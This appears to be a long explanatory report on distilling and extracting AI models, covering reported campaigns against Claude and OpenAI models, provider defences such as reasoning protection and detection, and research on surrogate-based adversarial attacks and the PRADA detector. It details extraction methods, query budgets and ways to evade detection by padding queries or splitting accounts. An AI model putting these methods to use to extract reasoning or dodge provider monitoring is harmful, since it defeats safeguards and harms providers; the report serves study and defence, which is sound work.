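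According to Anthropic, nearly 3 million exchanges came from just over 3,500 accounts on the busiest day of the Alibaba campaign. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens in the prompt and 1,000 in the answer, one account's use would cost about $41 a day, or $1,230 a month, at Claude Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A subscription at, say, $200 a month would save more than $1,000 of that if its limits allowed such use.

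Other copiers buy access from resellers, which matter in this market because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Anthropic said that the resellers opened thousands of accounts with false identities, and that some used stolen credit cards or access keys. Some also saved their customers' conversations without telling them and sold the transcripts. A company that buys these transcripts gets answers that the reseller's customers have already paid for, so it does not have to pay for new ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the transcripts as "just a happy by-product" of a business that exists to sell access.

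Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using Claude to answer some Kimi users and keeping the exchanges for training. Those users supplied realistic prompts, which Moonshot would otherwise have had to invent. Some of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude contained the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people.

These practices all break the providers' terms, but they do not all avoid a fee. Someone using a stolen card leaves its owner with the bill, and a team sharing a subscription pays less than the metered price. A company that pays a reseller the full price may avoid no fee, but it still breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions. OpenAI's policies also forbid customers to train a competing model on its models' answers. Anthropic's February count can't be turned into a figure for lost revenue, because it does not separate paid exchanges from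 unpaid ones and Anthropic's own rules barred it from selling the queries to these companies.

The larger saving comes after training, when the student's owner can use it instead of buying access and can also sell it to others. The fixed cost T in the break-even formula for Amazon and BigML is much larger here, because it includes the computers and staff needed to train a large model. Developing such a model without copying is also much more expensive. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, cited data from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. He argued that competitors that distil can undercut companies that must earn back such sums.

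### The Alibaba campaign at list price

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies gave the average length of an exchange, but billions of tokens across millions of exchanges suggests roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Exchanges in programming tasks can be much longer, because the software sends the model earlier messages and files with each new request. The estimate below therefore uses both a short exchange and a long one.

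| Assumed exchange | Cost of one | 28.8 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens sent, 1,000 written | $0.048 | $1.4 million | $7.2 million |
| 20,000 tokens sent, 2,000 written | $0.24 | $6.9 million | $36 million |

These figures all use Fable 5.2's price. Alibaba queried the earlier Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the totals would change in proportion to those models' prices. The figures also don't include discounts, and Alibaba may have paid much less by using shared or fraudulent accounts.

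Even $36 million is only 0.2% of the $18 billion that Wildeford cited, so raising the price per query would do little to deter a company of Alibaba's size. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings from distillation, because the $18 billion paid for two companies' research over several years, while the $36 million buys training data for a model that Alibaba must still build.

DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.6 million. NSA, CISA and FBI called the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. At list price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost between $7,200 and $36,000, which is less than 1% of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have queried other companies' models far more, and Anthropic's count may not cover the period when DeepSeek was training V3. But the bill for queries would have to be very large to add much to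 the $5.6 million. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what the American companies spent to develop the models that produced the answers.

### How much the student gains

Early evidence suggested that copying mostly changed a model's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters judged these models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that a better starting model would help more than further imitation.

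Their students were small, and the data contained few long reasoning traces, but both had changed by 2025. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 32 billion weights on only 1,000 questions, paired with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Its score on US competition mathematics problems rose from about 27% to 50%. The starting model already knew a lot of mathematics, and the traces seem to have taught it to work through a problem at length.

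DeepSeek's report on R1 (2025) found that a small model improved more by copying a stronger model than by training independently. The company trained one version of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on R1's reasoning and another by large-scale reinforcement learning. On the same competition, the first solved 72.6% of the problems and the second 47.0%. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

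OpenAI has tested how much of the gain depends on seeing the full reasoning, an experiment it published in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The teacher was a model of the GPT-6 Astra class working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students began as the same model. One trained on the summaries of the reasoning that ordinary users can see, and the other on the complete text. Both then had a little reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), reported their scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill:

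| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the largest allowance for thinking, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench: the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% and the other scored 13.6%. A student that has learned to reason at length may run out of tokens under the smaller allowance.

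Because both students learned from the same teacher, the experiment measures the value of hiding the reasoning, not the total gain from distillation. It suggests that hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection, since after reinforcement learning the student with summaries still reached about 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro.

Anthropic reported that, in its own research, distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that general reasoning carries over to the student model, which could get better at dangerous biological or cybersecurity tasks even when the collected exchanges hardly mentioned them. The student does not inherit the safeguards that make Claude refuse such requests.

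The number of exchanges is thus a poor guide to what a copier gained. A thousand well-chosen traces can be more useful than millions of routine ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that the result also depends on how much computing power the copier has for training. Anthropic likewise argued in February that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

### Doubts about attribution and effect

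Anthropic said it identified the companies using evidence that included network addresses, payment methods shared between accounts, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic also matched the company's public product plans. Other companies in the industry had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

This is more than OpenAI offered in September. Johnson noted that OpenAI's statement contained no technical evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot, and the company declined to add any "for security reasons". In both cases, the underlying records belong to a competitor of the accused company.

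Identifying the people behind a group of accounts is also easier than determining who sent each request and why. Anthropic described a reseller with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building its training systems. A count of exchanges attributed to a company can therefore include some that never became training data.

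The accused companies have said little in public about the details, but DeepSeek did answer the older charge about R1. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which may have included text written by other companies' models. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation, but the article included no reply.

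The agencies' claim about DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. NSA, CISA and FBI listed twelve American models that DeepSeek had supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the agencies' list | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | March 2025 |
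| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these can have helped to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies most likely meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and kept their names. That would explain most of the list, but Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still fall outside a period that ended in mid-2025. The $5.6 million figure is for the original V3, so distillation from models released months later cannot make it misleading. However, the list does not rule out distillation in training the original models, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time.

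The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so using it required no fraudulent account. The agencies treated it like the other models, which makes it harder to distinguish covert extraction from the ordinary distillation they call legitimate. Fortune (2026) had raised a similar question about standard industry practice when it covered Anthropic's accusations in February.

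There is good evidence that several companies collected a great deal of Claude's output, and experiments show that such data can improve a model considerably. But this does not establish the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Testing that claim would require comparing, say, Qwen as released with Qwen trained without the disputed data, which only Alibaba could do. Just Security, a law and policy journal, made the more defensible claim that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

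### Defences and their cost to customers

Providers look for accounts that behave alike, because a request for data analysis that is unremarkable on its own becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised companies to watch for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that go straight to their limit. This would help detect accounts like those in the Alibaba campaign, with hundreds of exchanges a day. It would have missed the July campaign against OpenAI, in which 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of only four each. To detect such a campaign, the provider has to connect the accounts with one another. OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞.

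Closing accounts has a limited effect because resellers replace them. Providers have therefore also made each answer less useful to a copier, mainly by protecting the reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for it, and separate classifiers check what users send and what the models return. Its newer models also tie each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. In OpenAI's tests, six AI models played the attacker and adapted to the defences:

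| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defences |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% |
| reasoning from the current question | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% |

The two columns differ in both the model and the defences, so the improvement isn't due to the defences alone. Even at a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who could afford a million attempts would get data from 2,000 of them, although so many failures would be easy to notice.

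In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence pointed to a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collected. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quoted the underlying measure, the number of reasoning tokens extracted, as "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

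That is a large reduction, but Anthropic can count only the extraction that it recognises. If exchanges fell in the same proportion, a campaign of 151 million would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 million. Fifteen million is close to the total that Anthropic reported in February. A limit of 1.5 million would hamper a company that wanted to copy Claude's skills broadly, but it is still 1,500 times the number of examples in the *s1* experiment.

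A provider can also alter its answers. The agencies recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful to them. Shafran and colleagues found that wrong answers to unusual queries could spoil copies of image classifiers. This is harder with language models, because a copier's prompts can look just like an honest developer's. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without warning. The agencies also reported that distillers already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such measures.

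The other defences also affect honest customers. Many developers shorten or summarise the early part of a long conversation to save tokens. With OpenAI's new models, this makes the system discard any reasoning that came after the changed part. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and sometimes produces a worse answer. OpenAI offers a tool that shortens conversations without this loss. Businesses that resell direct access to its models now need approval in advance.

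Anthropic said its defences wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a customer who sends a million requests a month, that could mean several hundred failures, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests. It also asked some developers to change their software. OpenAI did not give a rate of wrongly blocked requests in its November account of its defences.

### The law

A distiller who breaks a provider's terms of service may be sued for breach of contract, and using a stolen card is a crime whatever the purpose. Distillation itself is harder to prosecute. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that "theft" is the wrong word because a distiller never obtains the model's weights or source code. Copyright is also a poor fit, because it could protect the software code but distillation does not copy it.

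US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale when the Alibaba accusation became public, as Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Fortune*. In April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had blamed deliberate, industrial-scale distillation mainly on entities in China, in a memorandum described by the think tank CNAS (2026). OpenAI now supports a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract capabilities in this way. Such a law would have to distinguish these companies from the many developers who distil with permission.

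### Copies as a means of attack

None of these disclosures reports that anyone used a copy to attack the original model. The companies and agencies complained of lost advantage and of copies that lacked safeguards. When copiers needed to get past a defence, they experimented on the target itself. Anthropic described one lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract its reasoning, and then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A good surrogate would have let the lab test those methods without Anthropic seeing the attempts.

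The lab may not have had a good enough surrogate. A student model that has learned programming from Claude does not necessarily recognise and refuse suspicious requests the way Claude does, and it does not learn the separate classifiers that guard Claude. A criminal who wants help with hacking may also have little reason to attack the original if a capable copy without the original's safeguards is freely available. Researchers have used a copy to help attack ChatGPT, but only in experiments.

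## MetaMind, Amazon and Google: fooling a remote classifier through a surrogate

The lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 trial requests had to run its experiments where Anthropic could see them. Ten years earlier, Papernot, Jha and colleagues had shown in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) how to hide such experiments when the target is an image classifier. They trained a surrogate on the target's answers, used the surrogate to design altered images, and sent those images to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind, an automated online deep learning service, misclassified 84.24% of them. Amazon's misclassified 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

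The researchers had trained all three classifiers in their own accounts, so nobody relied on them, and they told the three companies about the attack. The task was easy, since the classifiers only had to recognise handwritten digits, with ten possible answers and images of 28 by 28 pixels. But the attack used little information. The researchers didn't know what kind of model MetaMind or Google had built, kept the 50,000 training images out of the attack, and used only the label from each answer, discarding the probabilities that Amazon also returned.

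### Building a surrogate from labels

The attack on MetaMind started with 150 digits that the target had not trained on. The researchers then repeated four steps:

1. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the surrogate from scratch on the images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each old one by shifting its pixels in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest.
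4. Add the new images to the collection and start again.

The third step uses the formula

new image = old image + λ × sign(slope),

where the slope shows how the surrogate's output for the recorded label responds to each pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the researchers set λ to 0.1. If an image had two pixels at 0.5 and 0.3, with slopes of +0.8 and −0.2, the new image would have pixels at 0.6 and 0.2. The surrogate's output changes quickly in this direction, so the target's label for the new image helps to correct the surrogate where a small error matters most.

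Each round doubles the collection, so starting with 100 images requires 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 labels after six rounds, the figure the paper gives for MetaMind. The run that reached 84.24% started with 150 images, which makes 9,600 labels. To reduce the number of queries to Amazon and Google, the researchers tried extending only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. Six rounds then took 100 × 2³ + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

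They had also tried querying the target with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. A digit classifier must output one of ten digits even when given static, and its answer reveals little about how it distinguishes a real 4 from a real 9. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues used their own digit classifiers to test a method that starts from random points. After 102,400 queries, the surrogate agreed with the target on random images better than any other they tried, but scored only 6.3% for agreement on real digits. The method of Papernot and colleagues scored 95.1% with the same number of queries.

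### Misclassification rates and query counts

MetaMind took 36 hours to train its classifier, which was 94.97% accurate. The surrogate was only 81.20% accurate. The researchers then altered 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel's value by the same amount, up or down, to increase the surrogate's error. With a change of 0.3 per pixel, these images produced the 84.24% misclassification rate.

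A change of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white. The authors say that people could still read the digits, but experiments on photographs usually allow much smaller changes. The rate also includes the roughly 5% of digits that MetaMind would have got wrong anyway.

The attack also worked without images from the same collection as the target's training data. In a second run, the researchers started with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The resulting surrogate was only 67.00% accurate, yet MetaMind misclassified 78.72% of the images designed using it.

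For Amazon and Google, they compared two kinds of surrogate, a neural network and a logistic regression. The table gives the share of altered images that each service misclassified:

| Queries to build the surrogate | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with the query-saving method | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
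| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

At the prices of the time, 800 queries cost 8 cents on Amazon and 40 cents on Google. Misleading the Amazon model was much cheaper than copying it exactly by solving equations, which would have taken about 10 × 785 = 7,850 queries and required the model's output probabilities.

### Why an inaccurate surrogate was enough

The fast gradient sign method uses the surrogate only to decide whether to lighten or darken each pixel. A surrogate that misclassifies many digits can still give the correct direction for most of the pixels that matter. Papernot and colleagues compared these directions in a surrogate and a target and found that they agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. In a test on traffic signs, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42%.

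The surrogate's design mattered more than the paper suggested. In one test with a perturbation of 0.4 per pixel, images made with a surrogate of the same design as the target fooled it 76% of the time, compared with 43% to 66% for eight other designs. The paper described the effect as limited and noted that the other designs levelled off at 72% to 80%. Juuti and colleagues tried 20 mismatched pairs of designs, and 19 transferred worse than a matched pair.

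They also repeated the attack of Papernot and colleagues on their own digit classifiers, with much weaker results. Even after 102,400 queries, the single-step method fooled the target only 24.4% of the time. Taking several smaller steps raised this to 57.4%, while random changes of the same size fooled the target 7.5% of the time. The surrogate clearly helped, but a success rate of 84% or 96% on one digit classifier doesn't guarantee a similar rate on another.

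Returning only labels gave the target some protection. With 50 starting images per digit and no artificial ones, attacks made with surrogates trained on labels fooled the target 48% of the time, compared with 65% for surrogates trained on full probabilities. Both kinds of surrogate agreed with the target nearly equally often on ordinary images. Hiding probabilities may therefore do little to stop copying but still make the copy less useful for attacks.

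### What offline trials save

Once the surrogate exists, the attacker can try any number of images, step sizes and attack methods on it without paying the provider, and the provider sees none of the failed attempts.

The alternative is to experiment on the target itself. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, sent it slightly noisy versions of an image and used its scores to estimate which changes would help. Each estimate took 50 queries. When the target returned only labels, they replaced the score with a count of how often the desired label survived further random noise, which multiplied the work by 50. Their target sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and they wanted a particular wrong answer for each image:

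| What the target returns | Median queries per image | Cost at $1.50 per 1,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scores for every category | 11,550 | $17 | 99.2% |
| top label and its score | 49,624 | $74 | 93.6% |
| top label only | 2.7 million | $4,050 | 90% |

Getting a chosen wrong answer on a photograph is much harder than getting any wrong answer on a digit, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 800 queries on Amazon. A closer comparison comes from Juuti and colleagues, who calculated that the same method needs several thousand queries per altered digit, though this figure is probably also for chosen answers. At 3,000 queries each, altering 100 digits would take 300,000 queries, while a surrogate built with 2,000 queries can be used for all of them.

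An attacker who queries the target throughout has the advantage of knowing when an image works. An image designed on a surrogate may fail, which is a serious drawback for someone who needs one particular image to fool the target. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the image service Clarifai that used several ready-made surrogates. Only 18% of its images produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen.

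Surrogate and query-based attacks work well together. In *SoK*, a review of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) designed images on four ready-made surrogates and sent them to the target. They then used a query-based attack only on the images that had failed. The combined attack succeeded every time and took an average of 117 queries per image, compared with 2,317 for the query-based attack alone. If the failed images also took an average of 2,317 queries, only about 5% of images can have failed at first. However, the target returned scores for every category, which few commercial services do.

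Free experiments on the surrogate also don't reliably show how well an attack will work on the target. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately but kept improving against the target long afterwards. As one attack ran longer, its success rate at making the target give a chosen answer rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. Against a target hardened by training on altered images, another attack peaked after about ten steps, although its results on the surrogate kept improving. An attacker who tests only on the surrogate can't tell whether running an attack longer will help against the target, and may have to query the target to find out.

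### Photographs and commercial services

Digits are an unusually easy target. Suya and colleagues say that surrogate extraction of the kind Papernot and colleagues used fails on complex image classification. They didn't test this claim, but results from Juuti and colleagues are consistent with it. On traffic signs, which come in 43 types, the original method scored only 16.9% for agreement after about 110,000 queries. Attacks using those surrogates still caused a chosen wrong answer 41.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% on digits, so poor agreement alone doesn't prove that a surrogate is useless for attack.

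Newer extraction methods generate their own queries and may work on harder tasks, but they need many more queries. Suya and colleagues mention one that uses at least 4 million queries on small photographs in ten categories. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that would cost $6,000.

Most tests on commercial image services have avoided the problem by training surrogates independently on public photographs, so they measure how well attacks transfer to real products but not how well extraction works. They are closer to practice than the 2016 experiments in one respect. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google service in those experiments trained a model on the customer's own small dataset, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on a large collection that outsiders don't have.

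Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, tested four such services with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, each applied to 200 photographs. The average results were modest:

| Service | Missed the correct label | Gave the surrogate's wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
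| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

A service can return several labels at once, so an image can get both the right label and the wrong one. This is why Alibaba's second figure can exceed its first. The authors warn against using the numbers to rank the services, partly because they had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct.

In another test, Mao and colleagues ignored the surrogate's gradient. They moved every pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, and redrew the pattern until it fooled the surrogate or they reached 1,000 tries. Google missed the correct label on 39.1% of these images, Baidu on 36.7%, Alibaba on 25.4% and Amazon on 16.5%, all higher than the averages above. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be a general weakness to degraded images, which an attacker could exploit almost without a surrogate.

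The averages include many poor methods, and a skilled attacker would choose a better one. *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (Goodman, 2020) reported success rates above 90% on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai with two queries per image. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested a newer method on Baidu, where its success rate was at least five percentage points higher than that of the other methods compared. The test used only 60 images, so five points is a difference of three images.

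### Hardened targets and hardened surrogates

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Papernot and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier of their own. They designed some attacks directly on the target, as someone with full access could, and others on a surrogate:

| Change per pixel in training | Change per pixel in the attack | Success when designed on the target | Success when designed on the surrogate |
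|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the outsider with a surrogate did better than the insider. Training against small changes had made the target's slopes misleading close to each image, without moving its decision boundaries far enough away. Researchers call this gradient masking. The surrogate had not been trained this way, so its slopes still pointed towards the boundary. Training against larger changes, of 0.3, nearly stopped attacks of that size.

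An attacker might respond by hardening the surrogate too. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates on 2,000 photographs, changing each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives the targets' remaining accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
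|---|---|---|
| adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

The adversarially trained targets classified roughly 59% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates therefore reduced their accuracy by a limited amount, while attacks built on hardened surrogates removed most of it. The authors think that adversarial training makes models rely more on an object's shape, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and less on fine texture. Different models share these features, so an attack that targets them transfers more easily.

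Mao and colleagues had found that adversarial training of the surrogate made little difference on commercial services, but that training used only about 5,000 photographs in ten categories, which may have been too few to produce the effect. Awad and colleagues used about 1.3 million photographs but didn't test any commercial service. Neither group extracted its surrogates from a target, so it is still unclear whether an attacker would get the same benefit from adversarially training a surrogate built from a few thousand labels.

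### PRADA and the pattern of queries

A provider can't see the offline trials, but it can look for the queries used to build the surrogate. Juuti and colleagues' detector, PRADA, checks how a client's queries relate to one another instead of judging each image separately. For every new image, it measures the distance to the closest earlier image from that client with the same label. To save memory, it keeps only some of the earlier images. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve.

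The method of Papernot and colleagues is easy to detect from these distances. If it changes all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1, the new image is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from the image it came from, so hundreds of such images create a spike at that distance. After collecting 100 distances, PRADA scores how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

On digits, PRADA raised the alarm after 120 queries, of which 100 were real images and 20 were artificial. With a surrogate built from the real images alone, the attacker got a chosen wrong answer only 1.2% of the time. PRADA raised no false alarms for the simulated customers at this setting. On traffic signs, it missed a variant of the attack that used larger steps until the researchers made the threshold stricter. That change caused many false alarms for customers such as a self-driving car, which photographs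 the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can add useless queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding 1,600 attack queries to a digit classifier would take at least 14,274 extra queries, and the simple methods they tried for generating those extra images failed. Dividing the queries among several accounts is easier, since PRADA examines each client separately.

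Later extraction methods didn't leave the same pattern. *ES Attack* (2020) generated its images from random starting points, and PRADA detected none of the 300,000 tested. According to the paper, PRADA also responded too slowly for a commercial service. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA works well against queries like those of 2016 but hardly reacts to natural photographs, or even to a mixture containing 30% of them. An attacker with a large stock of real images can therefore look much like a customer. PRADA also needs at least 100 queries from a client to detect an attack, far more than the typical account sent in the July 2026 campaign against OpenAI.

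## Google, Bing and Systran: translation systems copied and then misled

An attacker needs many realistic inputs to copy a complex model without standing out. For a translation service these are free, because anyone can download millions of English sentences. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, trained surrogates on translations from Google, Bing and Systran, a translation software company. The surrogates were nearly as good as the originals, so they could have replaced a paid service. The researchers then used the surrogates to design inputs that the originals mistranslated.

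Bad translations can do harm. Wallace and colleagues cite a case in which police arrested a person after Facebook translated their Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". The researchers reported their results to the three companies and deleted the copied data and models. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the attack.

The services returned translations without probabilities, so the copying used only the translated text, just as it had used only the labels from MetaMind. But a translation reveals far more than a label, because the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 5,000 to 50,000.

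### How BLEU scores a translation

Wallace and colleagues measured their copies with BLEU, which compares a machine's translation with a reference translation, usually a human one:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's tokens that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring tokens, and so on up to runs of four. B penalises translations shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

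For a German sentence in the paper about similar rooms elsewhere in the country, the human translator wrote "other places around the country" and the machine wrote "other places in the country". The rest is identical, and both versions have nine tokens, counting the full stop. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6, so the machine scores 66 out of 100, even though "in" is the more literal translation of the German. Researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set, which partly evens out such chance differences in wording.

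BLEU therefore measures resemblance to one person's wording. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Last Translation Benchmark* that such comparisons become misleading as machines approach human quality. BLEU is still useful for judging a copy, because it measures a surrogate's accuracy when the references are human translations and its fidelity to the target when they are the target's own output.

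### Copies with the wrong data or the wrong design

The researchers first copied German-to-English models that they had trained themselves on transcripts of TED talks. The target was a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Some surrogates used an older convolutional design. Some learned from the target's translations of European Parliament proceedings instead of the talks, which gave them three times as many sentences to learn from.

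| Model | Accuracy on talks | Accuracy on news | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | 34.6 | 19.8 | |
| surrogate with the same design and sentences | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| same design, parliamentary sentences | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
| convolutional design, same sentences | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| convolutional design, parliamentary sentences | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |

Even the surrogate with both handicaps lost only 0.8 BLEU on the talks. Two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting values scored 62.1 for fidelity to each other. All four surrogates were closer to the target than that, though the last one was only slightly closer.

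A surrogate trained on the target's translations of the talks also learned faster than the target had from human translations. Wallace and colleagues think this is because machine translations are simpler and more regular.

For other language tasks, the queries don't have to make sense. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) copied question-answering models for a few hundred dollars by sending them random sequences of words. Random noise had failed against the digit classifiers, but here both the target and the copy started from BERT, a published language model, so the copy didn't have to learn the language from the queries.

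### Three commercial systems

To copy the commercial services, the researchers took about 4.5 million English sentences from the training data of WMT14, the 2014 edition of an annual translation competition. They collected each service's German translations and trained a large Transformer on them.

| Service | News, original | News, copy | Talks, original | Talks, copy | Fidelity on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
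| Google | 32.0 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8 | 27.6 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 69.0 |

Every copy scored within 0.6 BLEU of its original on news. The copies also scored within 0.9 BLEU on TED talks, although their training sentences came from other sources.

Copying was especially valuable for Nepali, which has few published translations to train on. Google scored 22.1 for Nepali-to-English translation, while the best public system scored 15.1. A copy trained on Google's translations of about 2.1 million Nepali sentences scored 22.0.

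A customer could thus have had nearly the same quality without the service. Xu, He and colleagues later argued in *Beyond Model Extraction* (2022) that a copy could outperform the originals by learning from several services at once.

### The $10 estimate

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data for an English-to-German copy could cost as little as $10. That is the cheapest of three routes:

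| Route | Price in 2020 | Cost of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Google's paid service | $20 per million characters after the first 500,000 | $12,803 |
| Bing's paid service | subscription for up to a billion characters | $6,000 |
| free demonstration page | $0.0016 per hour for a rented computer | about $10 |

The Google figure is based on the sentences' total length, about 641 million characters. For the free page, the researchers assumed that a program could submit one sentence every five seconds. At that rate, 4,468,840 sentences take 6,207 hours, and renting a computer for that long at $0.0016 an hour costs $9.93. One computer would need more than eight months, but a hundred could finish in under three days.

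The estimate covers only the data, not the cost of training, which the researchers did on processors that Google provided through a research programme, or the time spent writing the software. It also assumes that the service never blocks or slows the requests. Many public demonstration pages had no limit at the time, according to Wallace and colleagues, but adding one would be easy.

A customer who pays Google's price for the data takes much longer to break even. They would have to translate another 640 million characters, roughly a thousand novels, to recoup the cost of the queries, and then still earn back the fixed cost T of making the copy.

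### Four kinds of induced error

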